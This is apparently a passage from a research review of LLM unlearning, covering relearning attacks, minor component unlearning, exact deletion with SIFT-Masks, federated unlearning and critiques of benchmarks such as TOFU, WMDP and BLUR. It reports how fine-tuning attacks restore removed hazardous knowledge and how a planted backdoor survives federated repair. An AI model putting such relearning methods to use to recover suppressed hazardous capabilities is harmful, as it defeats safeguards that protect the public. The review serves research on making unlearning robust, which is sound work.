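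Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found its benefits inconsistent and sometimes costly to the model's other abilities. They look instead at which parts of the internal activations unlearning changes. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions, the dominant components, and only slightly along many others, the minor ones. Existing methods mostly change the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. In a simplified theory, the share that relearning reverses along direction $k$ is about

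$$1 - e^{-c\sigma_k^2 T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ the number of relearning steps and $c$ a constant. If relearning has reversed 95% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the loss. Xiao and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning each unlearned model on 80% of the forget set and evaluating that model on the other 20%. The table gives accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, where the original model scored 57.6% and guessing gives about 25%. "MLP Breaking", an older method, pushes activations away from their original values. CIR, also older, filters dominant components out of the weight updates.

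| Method | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MCU barely helps RMU. It does better when combined with CIR, where the rebound shrinks from 17.0 points to 5.7 (last row). This exaggerates the gain, because about half of the reduction comes from a higher score before relearning.

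*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026), which proposes a defence, shows a larger effect on the biology questions. Fine-tuning on 60 examples raised the accuracy of an NPO-unlearned model from 26% to 63%. With extra loss terms, including one for plateau regions where the loss is nearly flat, accuracy after the same attack was 36%, which is still above guessing.

These tests don't all measure the same thing. *BLADE* (2026) tested a new unlearning method by fine-tuning on the forget set itself, and performance suffered. That text contains the answers, so the result can't show whether the model recovered the knowledge or learned it again. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) includes a useful comparison with a model trained without the forget set and then fine-tuned in the same way. In its experiments, less text could be recovered after NPO than after the other methods, including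 RMU. Hu and colleagues had found NPO easy to reverse and RMU harder, so the ranking of methods seems to depend on the test.

### Deleting a client exactly

Exact unlearning avoids this problem because it leaves nothing from the deleted data to recover. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025), by Kuo, Setlur, Smith and colleagues, cites the relearning study as a reason to want this guarantee. Its method, SIFT-Masks, combines separately fine-tuned models so that exact unlearning takes less computation.

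In the simplest version, the operator fine-tunes a copy of the same pretrained model for each client, adds together the changes in the copies' weights, and discards the copies. To delete a client, the operator retrains that client's copy to get the same change again, then subtracts it from the total.

Merging hundreds of models makes the result worse because their changes conflict. Earlier methods address this by storing a mask for each client, a list of which merged changes to apply when serving that client. One of them, EMR-merging, applies the merged change to a weight if the client's own change has the same sign. Suppose client A wants to raise a weight by 0.2 and client B wants to lower it by 0.6. The merged change is negative, so A's mask excludes it. If B then leaves, the merged change becomes positive and A's mask should include it, so A's old mask still carries information about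 B. Correcting every mask requires retraining every remaining client's model, because the operator has discarded those models.

SIFT-Masks instead draws a random sign for every weight before any training starts. During fine-tuning, each client may change a weight only in the direction of its sign, or leave it alone. The mask simply records which weights the client changed:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
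|---|---|---|---|
| Random sign | + | − | + |
| Client A's change | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Client B's change | 0 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

A's mask covers weights 1 and 2, and B's covers 2 and 3. To delete B, the operator discards B's mask and subtracts B's row from the total, which leaves exactly A's row. A's mask needs no correction because it depends only on A's data and on signs that nobody's data influenced. The experiments use an average instead of a total, which changes the scale but not the argument.

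Kuo and colleagues merged up to 2,500 models and report accuracy 5 to 80% above plain merging. The top figure comes from TOFU, where the score is the probability of the correct answer on the training questions. With 200 authors, plain merging fell to the level of a model without fine-tuning, while SIFT-Masks reached 99%. On three sets of social media and forum posts, the gain was 5 to 20%. With 2,500 Reddit users, SIFT-Masks reached 82% accuracy, compared with 59% for plain merging and 74% for one model trained on everyone's data. But the single model did better on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, where users' data is more alike and separate masks therefore help less.

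The reported reduction in compute, up to 250-fold, is based on the number of clients trained, not the number of training steps. If 500 clients leave one at a time, retraining on everyone who remains takes about 125,000 client trainings in total, while SIFT-Masks takes about 500. In these experiments, the single model needed at most 800 steps and each SIFT-Masks client needed 20, so for one deletion SIFT-Masks reduces the number of steps by at most 40-fold compared with ordinary retraining. SIFT-Masks also needs more training at the start, with 10,000 steps for 500 clients, so it uses less compute overall only if enough clients ask to leave.

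Storage also grows. Each mask takes 1/32 of the space of a full model, so 500 masks take about as much space as 16 models.

The guarantee covers only data that the operator used in this kind of fine-tuning. The method can't remove anything the model learned in pretraining, including most of what WMDP tests. Retraining must also reproduce the client's original weights exactly, with the same random seeds, software and hardware. The client's data must still exist when the deletion request arrives, so the operator has to keep the data to be able to remove its influence. Kuo and colleagues consider the hardware requirement reasonable for organizations that control their own computers, but it would be much harder to meet on millions of phones.

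### Unlearning in federated networks

SIFT-Masks can subtract a client's contribution because each client trains only once, independently of the others. In FedAvg, clients repeatedly train from the latest averaged model, so one client's data affects the updates that all the others send later. In *Split Federated Unlearning*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026) analyze this effect in a system that divides the model between clients and a server. They show that removing a client's last update doesn't generally produce the same model as training without that client.

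Most federated unlearning is therefore approximate. After the server removes a client's influence, the remaining clients usually train the model further to repair the damage, which can cause relearning by moving the model back towards its old state. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *FedCARE*, test for this with a backdoor, a pattern planted in one client's images that makes the model give a wrong label. After unlearning and ordinary FedAvg repair, the backdoor still worked 45.77% of the time. In FedCARE, the remaining clients retrain only the final part of the model, and the server removes any part of their update that points back towards the old weights. The backdoor worked 20.71% of the time with the first measure alone and never worked with both.

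This resembles the relearning study in that the backdoor returns through training on other clients' data. Here the server controls the repair, whereas Hu and colleagues let the tester fine-tune the finished model. Li, Chu and colleagues cite earlier federated unlearning research for the problem but not Hu and colleagues, so they probably came to it independently.

A model properly retrained without a client's data would still learn any general patterns that also appear in the remaining clients' data. In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore try to remove only what was unique to the departing client. By that standard, some recovery after unlearning is legitimate, and a relearning test should look for details that no remaining client could have supplied.

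Other federated work uses different checks. Chen and colleagues compare FedCARE and other methods by accuracy and by membership inference, an attempt to tell whether a given example was in the training data. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) also reports these two measures. Both are taken on the model after unlearning and repair, so neither would reveal knowledge that further fine-tuning could bring back.

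## What unlearning benchmarks fail to measure

A relearning test changes an unlearned model and then asks it the same questions again. Smith's group examined the benchmark questions in three other papers. A method can do well on a benchmark's separate lists of forget and retain questions and still fail when someone asks a slightly different one.

### Unlearning without changing the model

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested how well a model could do on three benchmarks without changing its weights. On the Harry Potter benchmark, they put a two-sentence instruction before every question, telling the model to answer as if it had never known the books and not to reveal that it had unlearned anything. GPT-4 then graded the answers to 300 questions for familiarity with the series, from 0 to 5. The instruction halved the score of Llama-2-7B.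 Twenty steps of fine-tuning lowered it further, but the instruction worked better on larger models. When given the instruction, GPT-4 refused to answer and scored lower than the fine-tuned models.

The instruction also lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model picks the most likely of four endings. Accuracy fell from 0.577 to 0.189, which is worse than guessing, while fine-tuning lowered it only to 0.557. The instruction made almost no difference on two of the other three tests. HellaSwag has nothing to do with Harry Potter, so the extra text probably interfered with how the model handles that kind of question.

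On TOFU, the instruction had no effect, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the answers instead. They gave GPT-4 each answer with the names of the authors to forget, and replaced the answer with a refusal if GPT-4 found information about any of them. With 20 authors to forget, this blocked 92% of the answers it should have blocked, and the system still answered 99.5% of the other questions correctly. Llama-2-7B was a much worse filter. It blocked so many answers that the system answered only 21% of the other questions correctly. But a hospital could not send patients' details to GPT-4. A small classifier trained on top of Llama-2-7B avoids that problem. It blocked 97% of the answers it should have blocked, and the system answered 93% of the other questions correctly.

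WMDP's answers are single letters, which contain too little information to filter, so Llama-2-7B instead judged whether each question would suit an ordinary college exam in biology or computer science. If not, the main model was instructed to give a random wrong answer.

| Questions | Original model | RMU | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 47.5% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% | 37.4% |
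| Hazardous chemistry | 45.8% | 45.8% | 35.3% |
| College biology | 68.1% | 63.2% | 66.7% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 48.2% |
| All general knowledge | 58.1% | 57.1% | 56.6% |

RMU removed more of the hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but the filter did better on chemistry and spared most of the ordinary virology.

Whether a filter counts as unlearning depends on what users can see. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall the copies, so later unlearning does little for anyone's privacy. Thaker and colleagues therefore consider unlearning for privacy meaningful only when people use the model through the company's own service. Those users see only the model's outputs, so a filter that produces the right outputs could protect the data as well as fine-tuning does. The benchmarks Thaker and colleagues studied also measure only outputs.

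The usual objection to unlearning with a filter is that the data's influence remains in the weights. Thaker and colleagues agree that a filter doesn't meet formal definitions based on retraining, but they point out that fine-tuned models can also output information the fine-tuning was meant to remove. The relearning study later gave more evidence of this, which weakens the case for fine-tuning. But filtering still isn't deletion, because anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filter. The case for filters also assumes that users ask ordinary questions out of curiosity and don't try to trick the system.

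A model that refuses to answer is also easy to tell apart from one that never learned the answer. In *GUARD*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared their method, which blocks forbidden words as the model writes, with prompting and output filtering, the kind of comparison Thaker and colleagues had recommended. When the task was to forget two TOFU authors, the output filter left no overlap with the forgotten answers and didn't affect answers about the other authors. But on TOFU's statistical comparison with a retrained model, where a perfect match scores 1, the filter scored 0.0002 and GUARD scored 0.165.

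### Questions that involve both sets

The group's next paper, *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024), turned from guardrails to benchmarks in general. It surveyed the 72 papers from 2024 in an online collection of work on unlearning in language models. Of these, 82% used separate forget and retain questions, and 31% used TOFU or WMDP. The collection may not be representative, as the paper acknowledges. TOFU and WMDP were released with warnings against reading too much into their scores, but several of the surveyed papers relied on WMDP alone.

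Separate lists reward a method that merely sorts questions, refusing some and answering the rest normally. To test for this, Thaker and colleagues joined pairs of TOFU questions into single prompts. One prompt asks for the name of an author born in Astana in 1952, whom the model should have forgotten, and of another born in Accra in 1953, whom it should still know. They show how three models respond:

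| Model | Forgotten author | Retained author |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | Gives a vague answer with no name | Names the author |
| Preference optimization, which teaches refusal | Refuses | Refuses |
| ECO, which uses a classifier to spot forget questions | Names the author | Names the author |

Only the retrained model treats the two questions differently. Across all the pairs, preference optimization and ECO mostly treated the entire prompt as something to forget, and their scores on the retained authors fell sharply. Gradient ascent's scores hardly changed, but they started lower. All three methods start from a model fine-tuned on TOFU, so prompt length probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

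The change to WMDP was smaller. Thaker and colleagues took the multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and replaced one wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the text WMDP supplies for unlearning. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new choice might have been correct. The original model generally did slightly better, as expected if the new choice was easy to rule out. RMU's overall accuracy fell by about 28%, to near the level of guessing. A version of RMU with extra training against attacks did worse than guessing in every subject.

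RMU scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text, so a single related term among the answer choices is probably enough to disrupt the model's response to a question. A student could get bad answers from such a model to harmless questions about viruses, and the standard retain score would not reflect this.

### Methods that fit the test too closely

Almost every question-answer pair in TOFU contains the full name of one author. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches each pair for the names to forget and returns a refusal when it finds one. With 20 authors to forget, it caught 99.7% of the questions about them and wrongly flagged no others. It missed one pair, which used only a surname. The near-perfect score is a reason to distrust the benchmark, because no one would expect such a filter to work on real people, who share names and can be described without being named.

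ECO's results on WMDP had a less obvious flaw. The testing software puts a line before each question that states its subject. Many of the retain subjects include the word "college", such as college biology, while the hazardous ones don't. ECO's classifier had learned to use this line, and it sorted the questions perfectly. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 37%, worse than chance. They examined the first version of the ECO preprint, so the result may not apply to later ones.

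A classifier still worked when Thaker and colleagues trained it on half of the test questions and tried it on the other half. It lowered accuracy on hazardous biology to 31.7%, about the same as RMU, and kept accuracy on general knowledge at 54.1%. But when they trained it on the scientific articles that WMDP provides for unlearning, it sorted the questions no better than chance. A developer would therefore need examples of the questions that users will ask.

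Some benchmarks also leave the correct score unclear. RMU lowered the virology score from 52.4% to 25.9%. WMDP counts this as lost general knowledge, but a model that had really unlearned how to make biological weapons might well know less virology. Without a retrained model for comparison, nobody can determine how much of the drop is damage.

Based on these cases, Thaker and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep some questions secret from developers, including questions in formats the developers haven't seen. They also recommend that benchmarks include membership inference and specify exactly which data to remove. This should preferably be data used only in fine-tuning, because retraining without it requires little enough compute to provide a proper comparison.

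Thaker and colleagues also ask researchers to use "unlearning" only for removing the influence of particular training data, and to call the suppression of a dangerous topic censorship or alignment. They say each study should state its threat model, meaning what an attacker can see and do. An attacker who can download the weights poses a different threat from one who can only send questions, and one who kept the old model can compare it with the new one. They want more work on exact unlearning and on training with differential privacy from the start, since even a very good set of questions can't prove that data is gone. SIFT-Masks, the group's method for deleting clients exactly, is in line with this advice.

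### BLUR

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a public benchmark, BLUR, based on this critique. It covers TOFU, WMDP, Harry Potter and RWKU, a benchmark about 200 famous people. BLUR provides combined questions and answer choices containing terms from the forget set for all four, and text for relearning for all but TOFU.

BLUR mostly scores answers by ROUGE-L recall:

$$\frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of } a \text{ and } b}{\text{length of } a}$$

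Here $a$ is the original model's answer to a question and $b$ is the unlearned model's. The score is the share of the original answer's words that reappear in the same order in the unlearned model's answer. A correct answer can still score low. If the original model answers "The kingdom of Iorek Byrnison is Svalbard" and the unlearned model answers "Svalbard", the second answer is just as correct but scores 0.14, because it repeats only one of the seven words.

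The next table gives BLUR's scores for Harry Potter. A high score is good on retain questions, but on forget questions it means that more of the old answer has returned. SCRUB trains a model to differ from the original on text it should forget and to match it on other text.

| | Gradient ascent | NPO | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain question alone | 0.311 | 0.302 | 0.256 |
| Retain question combined with a forget question | 0.142 | 0.151 | 0.104 |
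| Forget question after unlearning | 0.291 | 0.280 | 0.183 |
| The same after relearning on text about Harry | 0.491 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| The same after text about wizards and magic | 0.348 | 0.334 | 0.370 |
| The same after "Lorem ipsum" filler | 0.292 | 0.286 | 0.300 |

The combined questions cut all three retain scores by half or more, but the experiment lacks an important control because Hu and colleagues don't report the original model's ROUGE score on those questions. They report only its perplexity, which reflects how predictable the text is, not whether it contains the answer. In one of their examples, the original model states Euler's theorem differently when the prompt also includes a question about norovirus, which would lower its ROUGE score even though it hasn't unlearned anything. Some of the fall from 0.311 to 0.142 may therefore come from asking two questions at once.

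The results on TOFU suggest this isn't the whole explanation. Gradient ascent's score there fell only slightly, from 0.323 to 0.308. With an added penalty for changing the model's predictions on retain text, the score started much higher, at 0.586, and fell to 0.384. But the TOFU model has learned set answers to these questions, so it may handle two at a time better than the model in the Harry Potter test.

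Hu and colleagues also wrote 50 questions that can't be split in two, such as how the Weasley twins resemble Merry and Pippin from *The Lord of the Rings*. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. In more than 80% of cases, it gave the *Lord of the Rings* part a grade below 3. Hu and colleagues again don't report the original model's grades, and one of that model's printed answers includes the claim that the One Ring is not a physical object. Low grades after unlearning could therefore partly reflect a model that was already weak. It is also unclear what would count as a good answer from a model with knowledge of only one series.

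In the relearning tests, less relevant text sometimes raised scores too. For gradient ascent and NPO, text about Harry Potter restored far more of the forgotten material than filler did, but filler alone raised SCRUB's score from 0.183 to 0.300. SCRUB had made the model's writing on that subject much less fluent, so training on any text may have helped. On RWKU, text about car brands worked nearly as well as text about films and celebrities for gradient ascent, and slightly better for NPO. This fits Yoon and colleagues' objection that relevance matters less than BLUR suggests.

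BLUR tests changed answer choices more carefully than the position paper does. When Hu and colleagues inserted randomly chosen terms from a list of WMDP vocabulary, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, but fell from 61.0% to 49.7% for RMU. The earlier experiment with "SARS-CoV-2" had produced a much larger drop, so the size of the drop probably depends on the term. The weakness seems specific to RMU and perhaps similar methods, rather than general to unlearning.

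### Uptake of the critique

Others had also criticized the benchmarks. According to the position paper, Lynch and others had shown that Microsoft's Harry Potter model, trained on sentence completion, could still answer multiple-choice questions about the books. They had also tried a prompt as an unlearning method. MUSE had proposed judging methods by six criteria, including verbatim recall and privacy leakage. Thaker and colleagues mainly added attention to questions that depend on both the forget and retain sets. A later paper that calls for broader testing may owe as much to Lynch or MUSE as to them.

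OpenUnlearning most clearly takes up the position paper's criticisms. In the paper that introduced it, Dorna and colleagues agree that popular benchmarks are weak measures and that the division into forget and retain sets needs more scrutiny. They also say they plan to add the position paper's work. Three of them helped create TOFU, so they were conceding flaws in a benchmark of their own that had been criticized, although some also work at Carnegie Mellon, as Smith does. They had already replaced TOFU's original test questions with paraphrases, because the originals were also used in training.

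They set prompting aside as impractical once deletion requests accumulate, a drawback that the guardrail study also mentions. Their relearning test trains on the forget set and checks how fast the unlearned model improves compared with one that never saw the data. If the unlearned model gains 0.4 and the other gains 0.2, the test gives 0.5, which suggests that the unlearned model kept some of the knowledge. This comparison answers the objection that the model might just be learning the material anew, but the test differs from BLUR's.

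Dorna and colleagues also tested the measures on 30 models that had seen certain TOFU facts and 30 that hadn't. ROUGE separated the two groups with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer a model needs to see before it can complete the rest, scored 0.92. BLUR depends heavily on ROUGE, so small differences in BLUR's tables don't mean much.

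The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) presents BLUR as a response to forget and retain sets that are too far apart. *FAME* (2025) cites both BLUR and the position paper but addresses a different gap, the lack of data in languages other than English. Neither citation is evidence that anyone has tested a new method on the combined questions. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) calls BLUR particularly relevant but objects that it still tests only outputs, whereas TRIAGE examines where in the weights a method made its changes. The guardrail study had suggested a similar limitation, because a test of outputs alone can't distinguish a filter from fine-tuning.

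Other papers with no clear link to the group reach similar conclusions. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that unlearning methods look worse under a wider range of questions, because a model can suppress its answer to one form of a question and still keep the knowledge. The position paper *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" and that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability. This argument resembles Thaker and colleagues' distinction between unlearning and censorship.

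Researchers disagree about the advice to test unlearning on fine-tuning data. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, also recommends keeping test questions separate from training data, but warns that made-up facts added by fine-tuning may not represent realistic unlearning. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) concentrates on WMDP partly because TOFU and MUSE require extra fine-tuning, which can itself harm a model's general abilities. Fine-tuning data makes an exact comparison practical, but a fact learned recently from a small dataset may be easier to remove than one that appeared all over the internet.

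*K-Bench* (2026), which is about AI agents, describes TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as still the dominant unlearning benchmarks. It criticizes them for checking only a model's answers, when an agent might also reveal information in its searches or reasoning. *ICU-Bench* (2026) tests a long series of deletion requests and checks whether earlier deletions last, but it still scores forget and retain sets separately.

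*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, November 2026) used OpenUnlearning to compare eleven methods on TOFU and MUSE. It also added a criterion, whether a company can show a user that it carried out a deletion. But the paper's own system writes its answers with the original model and rejects drafts that contain forgotten material. The forgotten data therefore still influences the model that writes the answers, which is the old objection to guardrails.

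*PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta software that runs membership inference and tries to extract training data from models. Smith's former student Shengyuan Hu is a coauthor, but that doesn't show that Meta has adopted the critique or uses the group's tests. The software has no unlearning tests, and although the position paper also recommends membership inference for unlearning, such attacks had long been standard in privacy research.
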